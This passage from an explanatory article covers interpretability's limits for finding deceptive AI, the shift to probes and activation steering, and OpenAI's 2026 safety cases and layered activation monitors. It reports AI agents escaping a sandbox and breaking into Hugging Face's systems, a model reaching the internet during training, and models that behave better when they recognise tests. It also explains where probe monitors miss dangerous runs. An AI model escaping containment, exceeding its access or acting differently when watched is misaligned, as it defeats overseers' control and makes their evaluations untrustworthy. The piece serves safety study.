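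Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied a few weeks later in a personal capacity with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had previously believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He now thought that people who argued this were applying a double standard, because they pointed out the flaws in behavioural tests but assumed that interpretability had none as deep.

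Nanda's reasons include the errors in current tools and the way models store many concepts in the same neurons. Proving that something is absent is also especially hard. If researchers find no circuit for deception, they may have missed one, and Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule it out. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

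A commenter on the post suggested a way around this problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything undetected it might contain. Another commenter replied that published explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the small parts of a model that they address. That estimate is informal and looks too low for toy models, since Redwood Research's account of its bracket classifier did better. But the proposal is still far from feasible for a language model. It would also need a stricter definition of "understood", because researchers can reconstruct a computation without knowing what it does.

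Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda later added a note saying that Amodei's essay didn't explicitly claim that interpretability was the only reliable path. Nanda also sets a higher standard, tentatively defining "highly reliable" as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and his main concern is AI far more intelligent than people. A scan that caught 90% of problems would detect "most" of them but fall far short of that standard. They do disagree about how much interpretability is likely to improve. Nanda is not very confident in his view, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

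In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview extract, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect behavioural tests or any other method to do so either. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, since interpretability may catch problems that others miss. If two checks each miss 10% of problems, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but still 10% when they always miss the same ones. The benefit of adding interpretability to behavioural tests therefore depends on how often both miss the same problems, and nobody can assume that their failures are independent.

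### The turn to simpler methods

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task connected to a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading the reasoning it writes out. It recommends more complex methods only when these fail.

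Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simple *activation steering* was more effective than complex methods on a Claude Sonnet model. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while it runs. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress the direction for "this is a test", its good behaviour in ordinary tests may partly depend on recognising that it is being tested.

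This kind of experiment doesn't require a circuit, but some of the same problems apply. The direction may represent something broader than test awareness, and steering may disrupt the model in other ways. Steering with an unrelated direction of the same length is a useful control. Even with a clean result, researchers learn only how the model responds in the situations they tried, so the result is evidence for a safety case rather than a guarantee.

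Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe for dangerous behaviour calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is a vector of the model's activations and w and b are constants learned from labelled examples. It raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. The developer doesn't have to claim that the probe has found the model's mechanism, only that it catches a certain share of dangerous cases with a certain number of false alarms. Both numbers are much easier to measure than faithfulness.

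A probe's measured accuracy is reliable only for cases like those in the test. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post mentioned a probe that detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to a new generation of models. A probe may have learned to detect something that only accompanied deception in its training examples, much as a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus used to study it.

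Not everyone has given up on the ambitious version. Work on weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition continues, so far on fairly small models.

### What OpenAI's safety cases rest on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this incident and early evidence about the abilities of its upcoming Astra model made its work on safeguards more urgent.

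OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

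According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend removing training tasks that reward cheating, attacking the sandbox to find its weaknesses, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alert. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits beyond which training must stop. None of these measures requires a circuit explanation, and the guidelines don't cover models that people are already using.

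Evidence from a model's internals contributes to a safety guarantee mainly through monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The whole system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the classifiers, which it calls activation probes, as the first of several layers. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and actions, and a human decides whether to intervene.

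The later layers are necessary because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of dangerous runs and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. In 10 million runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real, so later layers have to separate the real alerts from the false ones. If those layers check only the alerts, they can't recover the five dangerous runs that the probe missed.

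OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it expanded the system. A case from September is better evidence because it was new. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. Two detected incidents also can't establish how many others the system would miss.

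*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process by November. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. During training, it relies heavily on security and sandboxing because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). A circuit explanation that could support a guarantee would help with this problem, but OpenAI's argument for continuing a training run depends mostly on what the model can reach and how quickly someone would notice if it misbehaved.
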